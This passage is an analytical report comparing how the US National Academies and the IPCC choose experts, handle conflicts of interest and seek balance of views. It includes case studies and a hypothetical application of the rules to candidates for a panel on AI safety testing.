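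The Academies also do not have to publish their reasons for choosing each member or for considering the committee balanced. This is partly justified, because candidates might refuse to be considered if a rejection for bias could become public, and a fixed formula would suit few of the very different subjects the Academies study. But a reader who notices that a view is missing cannot tell whether staff looked for a qualified person who held it and found none, decided the view was not credible, or never thought of it. The Academies could explain in general terms how they identified the relevant views without naming anyone they rejected.

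The lack of a standard for balance makes it difficult to prove that the National Academies have broken their rules. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group, examined how the Academies chose their panels and claimed to find serious breaches of the requirements on both conflicts of interest and balance. An undisclosed consulting contract is fairly straightforward evidence of a breach, but a lopsided membership is weaker evidence because the Academies can reply that the law lets them decide what balance is appropriate.

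### The primate committee

The National Academies announced a provisional committee to examine present and future needs for monkeys and other nonhuman primates in NIH-funded research. The Animal Welfare Institute complained in *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* that 10 of the 13 members had used animals, many of them primates, in research. Only three members had expertise in alternatives such as cell cultures and computer models, and two of them also used animals.

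The Institute, which campaigns for animals, objected most strongly to how the Academies had handled conflicts of interest. The Academies had flagged a potential conflict for two of the experts on alternatives, because they were involved with companies that produce them, but for none of the researchers who made a living from work with primates. The Institute concluded that the Academies saw only one kind of bias as a problem.

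The Institute's article gives no reply from the Academies. Their published rules suggest a defence on conflicts, because they distinguish a tie to a company from a scientific career. A company that sells alternatives may gain directly from a report that recommends them. A primate researcher may have just as strong a preference, but under the 2021 policy, research funding does not count as a conflict if the funder awarded it on merit and left the researcher free to publish. The unequal flags are therefore consistent with the rules and do not prove that the Academies favoured one side.

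The complaint about balance is more persuasive. Three of the committee's four specific questions concerned alternatives to animals, yet only three of the 13 members had expertise in them, which looks like a shortage whatever the members' opinions. The presence of ten animal researchers is harder to interpret. People who have worked with primates are the ones who know what the animals are needed for, and some may favour using fewer. Their careers alone do not show how many opposed a change, and the Institute did not report their stated views.

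### The greenhouse gas committee

On 7 August 2025, nine days after the EPA proposed to rescind its Endangerment Finding, the National Academies announced a fast review of the evidence on whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare. They announced a provisional committee on 20 August (National Academies, 2025) and published the report on 17 September. The report found the evidence of harm to be "beyond scientific dispute".

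This timetable left little time for public comment. A 20-day comment period from 20 August would have ended on 9 September, eight days before publication. By then the committee had held closed meetings on 20, 25 and 26 August. Any member added in response to comments would probably have joined after most of the drafting. The Academies moved quickly because they wanted to inform the EPA's decision before the agency's own comment deadline. According to Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution*, they chose several experts who had contributed to IPCC reports and the US National Climate Assessment, which made a rapid review easier. These experts already knew the literature, but they had also helped write earlier assessments of it.

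James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation on 3 September. In *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025), he accused members of the study committee of partisan bias, and the Oversight Committee alleged that they had failed to disclose conflicts as FACA required. But he also complained that no federal agency had requested the study. Section 15 of FACA covers committees that the Academies create under an agreement with a federal agency, so it probably did not apply, although the Academies' own 2021 policy did. The leaders of the House Science Committee made a more consistent criticism in April 2026. In *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Greenhouse Gas Study*, they questioned whether the study committee had been balanced and objected to the Academies' exemption from FACA's main requirements.

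The most detailed challenge came on 28 August 2026, when Comer (2026) wrote to the Academies' new president about nearly 1,500 pages of records the Academies had given him. Part of his case is weak. To argue that the Academies had decided on the result before they started, he quotes "beyond scientific dispute" from what he calls the press release announcing the review. But his footnote cites the release of 17 September 2025, the day the report came out, so the phrase was the committee's conclusion.

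Comer quotes an email that is better evidence. On 31 July 2025 Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to a donor that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers", meaning the Climate Working Group's report. She may well have been right, and most climate scientists would probably have agreed with her. But under the Academies' procedure the president has final authority over appointments, and the policy's test of open-mindedness applies to committee members, not to the person who appoints them.

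The records also include an internal request for funds with a stricter rule on opinions than the 2021 policy. It promised that the committee would not include people who had publicly taken strong positions "that could be viewed as politically-driven". Comer objects that many of the members had made extensive public statements in line with the eventual findings. That does not necessarily break the promise, since a scientist can state a firm conclusion about warming without appearing politically motivated. But such a vague promise was easy for critics to attack. Under the ordinary policy, the Academies could have accepted members with strong views and explained whether they thought members with contrasting views were necessary.

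Comer also raises the case of Inez Fung, a scientist whom the Academies considered for the committee. Their lawyer told him in December 2025 that they had rejected her because her work on related issues "presented potential concerns of bias". After leaving her off, they had her review the draft. This is defensible, though Comer finds it astonishing, because the Academies want reviewers with a range of views and the committee does not have to accept their comments. He also asks why Fung's record disqualified her when others with similar public statements could serve, and that question is harder to answer. However, he does not name any qualified scientist with an opposing view whom the Academies turned away.

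The Academies replied through their lawyer that some of the records Comer wanted, including staff messages about members' potential conflicts, were privileged, and that the First Amendment also protected the Academies from having to produce the documents. Carlos Martinez, an atmospheric scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, defended the Academies as "very transparent" in E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. They do publish names, biographies and disclosures, but they do not explain how they weigh one candidate against another. The reason for excluding Fung became public only because a congressional committee asked for it, and in August 2026 the Academies were still refusing to release the documents that might explain why they had judged the other members differently.

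## How bias and conflicts of interest are told apart and disclosed

The National Academies rejected Inez Fung because of concerns about bias, but their policy more often excludes people from committees for financial interests. Their 2021 policy screens nominees through a sequence of tests.

1. **Financial conflict.** A nominee normally cannot serve if she, her spouse or partner, or a dependent child has a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". The same applies if she currently works for an organisation with such an interest, advises it for pay, testifies for it, helps to govern it or receives research support from it.
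2. **Unavoidable conflict.** The Academies may appoint her anyway if they cannot find anyone else who has the specific expertise, is available and has no conflict. They must then publish the conflict on their website and in the committee's report.
3. **Relationships.** A member must disclose relevant relationships from the last five years. These include past jobs with affected companies, unpaid advice to them, and ties to any organisation that has taken a public position on a central issue.
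4. **Publications.** She must disclose any public statement from the last five years, written alone or with others, that takes a position on a central issue.
5. **Independence from sponsors.** Someone who works for the study's sponsor, or helps to run a private sponsor, may serve only if she brings unique expertise or perspective and has no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject. Her service must also not appear to compromise the committee's independence, and no law may forbid it.

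Shares, patents and business ownership count as financial interests, but diversified mutual funds and any asset worth less than $15,000 do not. Pay counts in any amount, so a nominee who earns $500 a year consulting for an affected company has a conflict, while one who owns $14,000 of its shares does not.

Committee members need not disclose research support under either the financial or the relationships test if the funder awarded it on merit and did not restrict the research or its publication. The Academies could still require disclosure under another clause, which covers anything that could, in their judgement, significantly affect how the public sees the committee's objectivity. The policy's example is a member of a fuel efficiency study whose adult daughter is a vice president at a major vehicle manufacturer.

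Much depends on how officials read "directly and predictably". The older policy also required a direct effect, which left a lot of room for interpretation. *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), an audit for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, describes a biologist who chaired a committee on guidelines for stem cell research while advising the biotechnology company Genentech. Academies staff saw no conflict because they thought the questions were about bioethics and would not affect one company differently from another.

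### Why money excludes people and opinions usually do not

In 2003 the National Academies called their conflict-of-interest rules "objective". That is realistic for money, because jobs, patents and shareholdings are matters of fact, but opinions are harder to assess. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) plans to ask panel members to sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The statement leaves out bias as "too subjective for the IAP to judge".

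There are two other good reasons to distinguish bias from conflicts of interest. A nominee cannot give up a belief on request the way she can sell her shares. Her opinion may also come from studying the evidence, which is what the panel needs her for.

The case against separating bias from conflicts of interest comes mainly from medicine, where panels that write treatment guidelines often include people who ran the relevant trials. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* uses a definition of intellectual conflicts that includes academic work likely to attach someone to a particular point of view. A panellist assessing her own study probably believes its results and has an interest in promoting them. Money may also be involved indirectly. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* argues that panellists who cite their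 own research in a guideline may improve their chances of future funding and promotion.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has treated some opinions as interests. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of NICE's guideline programme, reproduces the institute's definitions, under which a "personal non-pecuniary interest" can include a clear opinion reached through research on the treatment under review, or a public statement that others could reasonably see as prejudicial.

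Other writers think this stretches the idea too far. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, a review of the dispute, lists Bero and Grundy among those who consider industry money the real problem, and reports that Grundy and colleagues prefer to describe most "non-financial conflicts" as strong beliefs, predetermined views, experience or relationships. Their position has a practical advantage, because if every expert with an opinion has a conflict, the term no longer distinguishes a company's paid consultant from a scientist who has reached a conclusion.

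The evidence that money sways guideline panels is inconclusive. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review in which favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely where there were conflicts of interest. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none. The evidence about individual studies is better. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, cite research from several fields in which company-funded studies tended to favour the funder. But nobody has shown that a panellist's financial interests distort her judgement more than her attachment to a theory does. The better argument for treating the two differently is that officials can verify a financial interest and act on it.

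The 2003 policy sensibly addressed one kind of intellectual interest by barring people from any committee whose central purpose was to review their own work or their immediate employer's, although they could give the committee information. The 2021 policy does not repeat this rule. A body composing an AI panel would do well to restore it, since otherwise the inventor of a safety test could help decide whether the test works.

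### The IPCC's confidential forms

The IPCC also distinguishes financial interests from opinions, but it publishes much less. Before they start work, authors and review editors complete a form about their current jobs, consulting, research support, investments and intellectual property. The policy covers interests that are "significant and relevant" and sets no minimum sum. Past interests need not be disclosed if they could no longer reasonably affect an author's behaviour, whereas the Academies require disclosure of relationships that ended within the past five years.

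The bureau of the relevant IPCC working group reviews the forms. If it finds a conflict, the author may be able to resolve it by selling a relevant asset or staying out of particular discussions. The bureau can refer difficult cases to the Conflict of Interest Committee, which consists of the IPCC's elected Executive Committee and two legal experts from UN bodies. An author can also ask this committee to review the bureau's decision. Under the committee's method of work (IPCC, 2018), members who belong to that bureau must then step aside.

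In exceptional cases, the IPCC committee may let an author serve despite a conflict that she cannot resolve, if she makes a unique contribution and the committee thinks it can manage the conflict. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting her serve. This is better than the Academies' rule on unavoidable conflicts, which requires them to publish the conflict but does not mention an explanation. All other IPCC disclosure forms stay confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

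One section of the form is headed "Public statements and positions", but it asks only about expert opinion or testimony given for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process. An author who has written ten articles on one side of a dispute does not have to report them there. According to the IPCC background paper, the InterAcademy Council had suggested that the IPCC consider looking for signs of "a fixed position on a particular issue", but the policy contains no such test. Instead, the people who select authors are supposed to balance the authors' biases. They can read candidates' publications, but the public gets no list of the positions authors have taken.

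The IPCC asks for less because it wants to limit paperwork, so that the policy does not discourage participation or upset the geographical balance of its authors. But readers cannot compare an author's declaration with her public record, so they have to trust the IPCC's decisions about conflicts almost entirely.

### Five candidates for an AI panel

Suppose a federal agency asks the National Academies to assess the risk that advanced AI systems will escape human control and to recommend which safety tests the government should require of developers. The table applies the 2021 policy to five fictional candidates. None of them works for the agency, so all pass the sponsor test.

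| Candidate | Financial test | What she must disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI company with $200,000 of its shares | Fails because of her job and her shares | Her conflict, if the Academies call it unavoidable | Cannot serve without an exception |
| Professor with a company grant, awarded on merit and without restrictions | Passes through the exemption | Not the grant, unless the Academies ask for it | Can serve |
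| Signatory of a public letter calling AI an extinction risk | Passes | Her publications and probably the letter | Can serve if she has an open mind |
| Unpaid board member of a group that campaigns for strict AI laws | Passes unless the report could directly affect the group's finances | Her seat on the board and her publications | Can serve if she has an open mind |
| Public sceptic who says nothing could change her mind | Passes | Her publications, if she could serve | Cannot serve |

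To serve on the panel, the engineer would have to both resign and sell her shares, because either the job or the shares alone would give her a conflict of interest. She could then serve the next day and would only have to disclose her former job, though her knowledge and loyalties would hardly have changed.

Her exclusion also depends on the statement of task. Required safety tests would clearly cost developers money, but if the agency asked only for a summary of research on how AI systems behave, the Academies could argue that the effect on her employer was neither direct nor predictable, much as they did over stem cells. That argument would probably not convince critics.

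The professor would have a conflict if the company could block publication, or if it had awarded her the grant without judging the merit of her proposal. Accepting even a small consulting fee would also give her a conflict. An exempt grant could pay for her whole laboratory, because the policy does not limit its size.

The policy is less clear about whether the signatory has to disclose the letter, because it refers to statements that a member "authored" alone or with others, and signing a letter is arguably not the same as writing it. The Academies should ask about signed letters anyway, because they may learn more about her position from her signature on a one-sentence warning than from a dozen technical papers.

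In an example very close to the board member's case, the policy requires disclosure from someone on the board of a non-profit that has taken a position on funding for weather satellites, if the study is about investment in weather forecasting. The 2003 policy was stricter in one respect, since under it the current president of a professional society with a fixed position on the issue might have a conflict. If the campaign group helped pay for the AI study, its board member would probably fail the sponsor test, since board members usually help decide the group's policy.

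The sceptic fails because of the clause on open minds. Someone who was certain that AI would kill everyone and said no evidence could change her mind would fail for the same reason. But the sceptic could have passed with the same opinion if she had said only that she had seen no good evidence of danger so far.

Of the three candidates who can serve, one has warned publicly about extinction and another helps run a campaign for stricter laws. The tests exclude the only declared sceptic. Each decision follows the policy, but a panel of these three would be open to an obvious complaint about balance. The Academies would then have to consider appointing a more open-minded sceptic.

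### When the experts work for the companies

Excluding the engineer is a greater loss in AI than in many other fields. A few companies build the most capable systems and do not publish everything they know about them. Medical panels have a similar difficulty with drug companies, but academics can usually study a drug once it is on sale. An outside researcher may be able to use an AI system without learning how the company trained it.

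The exception for unavoidable conflicts could bring some employees onto the panel, depending on how selectors define the expertise they need. If they want "experience of training the largest models", nearly every candidate will have a conflict, and the Academies can call each one unavoidable. Selectors who want only "knowledge of machine learning" can find plenty of professors, but the panel might then have no one who knows how developers work in practice.

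Krimsky and Schwab concluded that six of the 20 members of a National Academies committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts, and that these six had all of the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. Excluding them without finding replacements would have made the committee more independent but much less competent.

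A panel can use company knowledge without giving employees a vote on the conclusions. Employees can present evidence at open meetings, as outside experts often do for the Academies. The panel can also appoint people who have left the companies and sold their shares. Or it could use the IPCC's method of keeping an author out of particular discussions, but that would be hard if the whole report concerned her employer's products.

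Financial screening may also change the panel's mix of opinions. If company researchers are on average less worried about AI than university researchers, excluding them makes the panel more worried. If they are more worried, excluding them has the opposite effect. A selector could check for this by comparing the known views of all the candidates with the views of those who remain after screening. The Academies' policy does not require this check.

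### What outside audits found

Outsiders cannot see the confidential forms that members give the Academies, so auditors have searched public records for undisclosed interests. These searches may miss some interests, and auditors usually cannot tell whether a member failed to declare an interest or officials knew about it and decided it did not matter.

Goozner and Maudlin examined 21 committees with 320 members over about three years. They counted a member as having a direct conflict if the member had a financial tie within the last five years to a company or industry with a stake in the study. At least 56 members, or 18 percent, had such a conflict. The Academies had disclosed members' industry ties on their website in only 46 percent of cases.

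The Academies' policy at the time covered only current interests, so the 18 percent does not measure rule-breaking. It also does not represent all committees, because Goozner and Maudlin did not choose theirs at random, and most of the ones they chose dealt with disputed health or environmental regulations. One disagreement concerned a scientist on a committee about the benefits and risks of seafood. The tuna and food processing industries had helped fund his study of the same subject. The Academies' executive director replied that the scientist had finished the study and submitted it for publication before he joined the committee.

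The audit also found that 66 members leaned towards industry, while nine leaned towards environmental, health or other public interest groups. This comparison is weaker than the count of financial ties because long-term industry funding could count as a lean towards industry, but government funding could not count as a lean towards public interest groups. Some scientists who favoured strict regulation may have been counted as neutral as a result. Goozner and Maudlin wanted committees to have at least as many public health scientists as pro-industry ones, which would guard against industry dominance but ignores how opinion divides in the field.

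Academies staff said they relied on what members declared, plus anything the public sent in, because there were too many members to investigate. The weakness of this arrangement became clear on a committee about perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel. The Academies had said that one member no longer worked for industry, but he turned out to have co-written a new report for defence contractors, and the Academies made him resign.

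Krimsky and Schwab examined the 20-member committee behind the Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, in which the Academies said they "did not identify" any conflicts among the members. They searched journal disclosures, CVs and patent databases for 2012 to 2016, looking for patents, shares, company funding, employment, consulting and seats on advisory boards. Six members had ten such interests between them. Five had company research funding, and five had patents or patent applications. All ten interests favoured genetic engineering.

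Krimsky and Schwab concluded that five of the six appeared to meet the Academies' own definition of a conflict. This is plausible but not certain, because several of the patents belonged to universities or research foundations, and an official could doubt that a broad report would directly affect the inventors' earnings from them. Schwab also worked for an advocacy group, Food & Water Watch, though readers can check the patents and journal disclosures. The Academies' position is harder to defend for two of these members, because somebody had written to the Academies about their patents and company funding.

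The National Academies (2017) replied that all the members had complied with a "stringent, well-defined, and transparent" policy. They called it "unfair and disingenuous" for the critics to apply their own idea of a conflict. They also noted that the committee had published the funding sources of hundreds of the studies it cited. They did not discuss any of the six members' interests, so a reader could not tell why they considered those interests acceptable.

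The committee behind a 2011 report on pain drew similar criticism. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* and MedPage Today found that nine of its 19 members had financial ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the report, according to the Press Herald. Some were consultants, and others were officers or board members of groups that took money from these companies. The Institute of Medicine, the part of the Academies that produced the report, said its policy was to keep members' disclosures confidential. The chairman defended his colleagues' integrity.

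The report had a large influence through its estimate that about 100 million American adults had chronic pain, which the National Academies announced in *IOM Report Calls for Cultural Transformation of Attitudes Toward Pain* (2011). The head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later cited the figure when critics attacked her agency for approving a powerful painkiller. Michael Von Korff, who had co-written the paper behind the estimate, called it "a little misleading" and said chronic pain substantially impaired only about 20 to 25 percent of adults. The chairman said it was the committee's best estimate. The investigation did not show that members' company ties had affected the number, but the Academies had not told readers about those ties, so readers had been given no reason to look for such an effect.

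Publishing the names of a provisional committee can prevent some of these problems. In 2016 the Academies dropped four doctors from a panel on painkiller abuse before its first meeting, after concerns about their apparent ties to drug companies (Medical Xpress, 2016). A spokeswoman would not explain the decision.

### The changes of 2017 and 2021

Two months after dismissing Krimsky and Schwab's study, the Academies announced changes. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, they would print conflicts of interest in the reports themselves, not only online, and would hold staff to the same conflict rules as committee members. They were also considering whether to take past relationships into account. According to a press report reposted by the campaign site GMWatch, a National Research Council official said that support for such a review had been growing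 for a couple of years.

The Academies had still not adopted the five-year disclosure rule when they published a report on drug prices in February 2021. The report's committee had examined whether companies sold cancer drugs and other medicines in oversized vials, so that patients paid for doses that hospitals threw away. It advised Congress not to make the companies refund the waste. According to *POGO Urges the National Academies to Fix Its Conflict-of-Interest Policy*, a letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, at least seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. Another two had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. One of the seven was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck, which sold drugs in oversized vials.

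The September 2021 policy would have dealt with some of these cases. The witness would probably have had a disqualifying conflict, because the policy lists expert testimony for an affected company. Other members would have had to disclose consulting that ended within the last five years. The seafood scientist would probably have had to disclose his completed study too, unless his funding qualified for the exemption.

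In other respects the policy became more lenient. The Academies raised the minimum for financial assets from $10,000 to $15,000, although Krimsky and Schwab had recommended abolishing it. The Project On Government Oversight points out that a member of a drug pricing committee could own just under $15,000 of shares in every drug company. It also objects to the exemption for research grants, because a doctor who depends on a company's money has a reason to please it even if the grant has no conditions. Under this exemption, the Academies might not have to disclose some of the company funding that Krimsky and Schwab found among the crops committee's members.

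The Academies themselves also take money from companies, but the 2021 policy covers only committee members. Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the Academies up to $5 million, according to Krimsky and Schwab, and the crops report did not mention it. The National Academy of Medicine (2023) answers that strict procedures keep donations from interfering with studies, and that the Academies accept private sponsorship only if it does not threaten their independence. An AI panel would face the same question about its independence if its host took donations from AI companies, or from foundations that campaign about the dangers of AI.

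## How the IPCC selects its authors

The IPCC asks governments and observer organisations to nominate authors, whereas the National Academies look for their own committee members. Observer organisations are universities, international agencies, charities and other bodies that the IPCC has admitted to its meetings. The IPCC (2013) set out the procedure in Appendix A to the principles that govern its work.

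An assessment report has three volumes, each from a separate Working Group. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers how to limit it. Each Working Group has an elected Bureau of scientists, led by two co-chairs, and a staff called the technical support unit. "The Panel" means the member governments in session.

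### From an outline to a list of names

Work starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft the report's outline. The Panel then decides whether to commission the report and agrees on the outline, and authors are chosen only after that. The IPCC used to choose authors before agreeing on the outline. Hughes, drawing on interviews with participants, reports in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* that the IPCC changed the order partly because the managers of the Third Assessment Report found that their authors lacked the expertise for some sections. The present order avoids that problem, but governments now settle the topics first, and an expert whose subject is not in the outline has little chance of being selected.

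The IPCC then calls for nominations. Each government has a "focal point", often an office in its environment ministry or weather service. Candidates send it a form and a CV of up to four pages. They may also apply through an observer organisation (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). Some focal points forward every application, while others select among them. The British focal point forwarded all 154 it received for the Fifth Assessment Report. Standring warns in *Participant Diversity* that this stage can become political, because officials may ask whether an expert is likely to agree with government policy.

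Some governments nominate no one. Among those that replied to an IPCC survey about the Fourth Assessment Report, half of the 22 from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist countries) had made no nominations, compared with under a tenth of those from developed countries. Only 38 of 194 members replied, and Hughes suspects that the rest were even less active.

The Working Group Bureaux select the authors. For the Seventh Assessment Report, nominations closed on 17 April 2025. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) describes what followed. Staff matched the nominees' expertise to the outline, and Bureau members picked 15 people per chapter. From this long list, they chose three Coordinating Lead Authors, five or more Lead Authors and one Review Editor for each chapter. The co-chairs then proposed teams, the Bureau commented by email, and everyone met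 in Geneva on 30 June to finish the selection.

Bureaux may also choose people who were not nominated but are "known through their publications and works". This is a useful safeguard against a government that refuses to nominate scientists it finds inconvenient.

Appendix A doesn't provide for public comment before the appointments, whereas the National Academies allow 20 days for it. However, the author lists go to the full IPCC Bureau, which can send them back. The Bureau sent back Working Group I's list for the Fifth Assessment Report because it wanted more authors from developing countries.

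### The aim without a number

Section 4.3.2 of Appendix A gives four aims for the authors of a chapter or report:

- the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise;
- geographical representation, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries;
- a mixture of people with and without previous IPCC experience;
- gender balance.

The first item covers the range of both views and expertise, so a Bureau could claim to have met this aim by mixing disciplines alone, as on the food additive panel.

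Each Bureau must report to the Panel on "the extent to which the aims were achieved". The table combines Working Group I's figures with those in the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025) and *Report by Working Group III* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the counts because three of the percentages Working Group III printed are off by one percentage point.

| | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
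|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees | 1,019 | 1,541 | 1,211 |
| Selected | 193 | 249 | 222 |
| From developing countries or economies in transition | 88 (46%) | 139 (56%) | 113 (51%) |
| Women | 83 (43%) | 129 (52%) | 92 (41%) |
| New to the IPCC | 118 (61%) | 163 (65%) | 133 (60%) |

Working Groups I and II also break their authors down by region. None of the three working groups gives figures on its authors' views. Working Group II states that its authors have "a range of views and professional backgrounds" but offers no evidence that their views vary. Working Group I quotes the aim and then says it paid special attention to gender, region, newcomers, and Indigenous and local knowledge. When the Secretary of the IPCC (2025) wrote to governments about the selection, he listed expertise, geography, gender and experience as the criteria and did not mention views.

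The Bureaux clearly steer selection towards the aims they measure. Women made up 32 percent of Working Group I's nominees and 43 percent of those selected. In Working Group II, Africa's share rose from 12 percent of nominees to 18 percent of authors, while Asia's fell from 23 to 13 percent. Nobody outside the Bureaux can tell whether selection also widened or narrowed the range of opinion.

One practical reason for this is that many chapters have no obvious sides to sort people into. Standring argues that an organisation that counts gender and geography may turn diversity into box-ticking and neglect differences of viewpoint, which are harder to measure. He is probably right, but the Bureaux could do better without a statistic by naming the two or three main scientific disagreements in each chapter and explaining how the team covers them.

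The IPCC (2025) appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees across the three Working Groups. It compares them with the Sixth Assessment Report's authors as follows.

| | Sixth report | Seventh report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and Review Editors | 721 | 664 |
| From developing countries or economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

The IPCC's fact sheet lists 743 people for the Sixth Assessment Report, a figure that differs from other counts probably because people join or resign during an assessment. Selection has become more competitive. The IPCC chose about 18 percent of nominees for the Seventh Assessment Report, compared with 25 percent for the Sixth.

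### Why the country counts differ

The IPCC says its 664 experts come from 111 countries, but in a Carbon Brief analysis, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, Tandon (2025) counts 90. The IPCC's website lists each author's country of work and country of citizenship. Tandon uses the country of work because earlier reports do not give citizenship. The IPCC does not explain its method in its announcement, but it probably uses citizenship, as Working Group I does when it reports "62 citizenships".

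The share of authors from the global south depends on whether they are counted by workplace or by citizenship. By workplace it is 42 percent, which is still a record. By citizenship it is 50 percent, close to the IPCC's figure of 51 percent for a slightly different group of countries. Of the 59 authors who work in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors by workplace, one of whom works for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but five by citizenship.

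Authors can reasonably be counted by citizenship, which may show whether people from a country took part, or by workplace, which shows the research systems they belong to. A Kenyan professor in London may understand Kenya's problems well and still rely on the same journals, grants and colleagues as a British professor there. Standring cites research on Working Group III which found that authors counted as southern often came from northern academic networks. A selector who wants different ways of thinking should therefore consider training and employment as well as citizenship.

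### Duties that apply to any team

Appendix A uses both author selection and drafting rules to get disagreement into a report. When experts disagree, Lead Authors should describe every view that has "significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for it. They must also record scientifically valid views that cannot be reconciled with the consensus. An author therefore has to describe a well-supported view even if she rejects it and nobody on her team holds it.

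The duty covers only views with significant support. This protects a report from false balance, since authors need not give space to every objection. But the procedures do not define "significant", and the authors decide which views meet the standard. A team whose members all think alike may, in good faith, underrate the support for a view they have never had to defend.

Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who do not draft the text. Their job is to check that the authors have properly considered comments from outside experts and governments, and that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately". If significant scientific differences remain, the Review Editors must ensure that an annex describes them. They also report in writing to the Working Group or the Panel. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so critics can check how the authors answered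 a particular objection. The National Academies offer nothing this detailed on the balance of their committees.

The IPCC created the role of Review Editor in 1999 after two disputes over its Second Assessment Report, which Hughes describes. In the *Wall Street Journal*, an American physicist accused Lead Authors of corrupting peer review by changing a chapter after governments had accepted it. The rules at the time neither allowed nor prohibited such changes. Another chapter valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones, and objections from developing countries delayed the report's approval. Better supervision of the authors' replies to reviewers might have prevented the second dispute.

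Review Editors have not been a complete safeguard. The Fourth Assessment Report had them and still contained a mistake about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. They are also not fully independent of the people who chose the authors, because one Review Editor on each chapter should normally come from the Working Group Bureau. The Lead Authors also keep responsibility for the final text.

### Who gets chosen, and who is heard

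Hughes reports that all three Working Groups used publication counts and journal impact to judge nominees for the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports. These measures favour people at well-funded universities who write in English. A Reuters ranking of the top 1,000 climate scientists included only five from Africa, four of them in South Africa. The measures may also favour established views, because newer ideas have had less time to be cited.

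Support units partly correct for this. Standring, describing his research with Lidskog, reports that staff and observer organisations helped with "filling in gaps" in chapter teams, typically by finding women and experts from the global south. Some staff told the researchers that they also chose people with modest publication records to help them develop their careers, a purpose the IPCC's formal rules do not mention. Standring concludes that outsiders cannot easily tell how much the written criteria and informal practice each shape the final teams.

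Some experts object to the IPCC's choice of authors. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and sent participants a questionnaire. Hughes quotes from the responses. One Coordinating Lead Author complained of "politically correct appointments" and considered half the Lead Authors in his chapter incompetent. A Lead Author from a developing country wrote that he and his colleagues had been welcome but out of their depth. Scientists in developing countries told the reviewers that their focal points sometimes did not know who the relevant experts were, or gave more weight to politics than to qualifications.

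Hughes explains the same complaints differently, arguing that participants mistake a lack of resources for a lack of ability. Authors in poorer countries may have slow internet connections, limited access to journals and no research assistants, and fast discussions in English are hard for second-language speakers. An African woman who answered another survey said she was as qualified and confident as her colleagues and fluent in English, "but I was never listened to". Both problems may be real, but individual quotations cannot show how common either is. The IPCC has at least acted on the material obstacles, with journal access and plans for paid assistants for authors from developing countries.

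The Coordinating Lead Authors have the most control over a chapter, because every draft comes back to them for editing and they usually help write the Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC tries to pair one from a developed country with one from a developing country or an economy in transition. All of Hughes's interviews indicated that the developed-country partner led the work. A chapter may therefore meet the geographical aim and still mainly reflect one partner's judgement.

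Once selected, chapter teams also recruit Contributing Authors to supply text, data or graphs on particular points. The IPCC says these people, who number many hundreds, help ensure that a report reflects the full range of scientific views. According to Hughes, however, they tend to be colleagues of the appointed authors or members of the same academic networks. In the first four assessments, 90 percent came from industrialised countries. They do not attend the authors' meetings, and the figures of 51 and 46 percent for the Seventh Assessment Report exclude them.

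Geographical balance can still be useful when members have unequal influence, because it may make a report more credible even if the additional members change little in the text. One participant told Standring and Lidskog that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representative.

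### Does selection keep critics out?

Critics of mainstream climate science have long claimed that a small group of insiders controls the IPCC and shuts them out. The best-known evidence is a set of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which became public in 2009. Hughes writes that the emails strengthened an existing perception that a few long-standing members were trying to keep critical science out of the reports. At about that time, the IPCC paid more attention to recruiting newcomers as it chose authors for the Fifth Assessment Report.

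The emails and the earlier accusation in the *Wall Street Journal* mainly concern what authors put into the text. Neither is direct evidence of how Bureaux choose authors, and in describing them Hughes does not identify any qualified critic whom a Bureau turned away.

About 60 percent or more of the authors in every Working Group are new to the IPCC, which is hard to reconcile with control by a closed circle. But nominees who had served before were much more likely to be selected. In Working Group I, 43 percent of nominated former authors and Review Editors were selected (75 of 174), compared with 14 percent of newcomers. In Working Group II the rates were 33 and 13 percent. A critic who has never served therefore has worse odds than a colleague who has, though this may be because former authors are more senior and better qualified. Working Group II also deliberately looked for experienced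 Review Editors.

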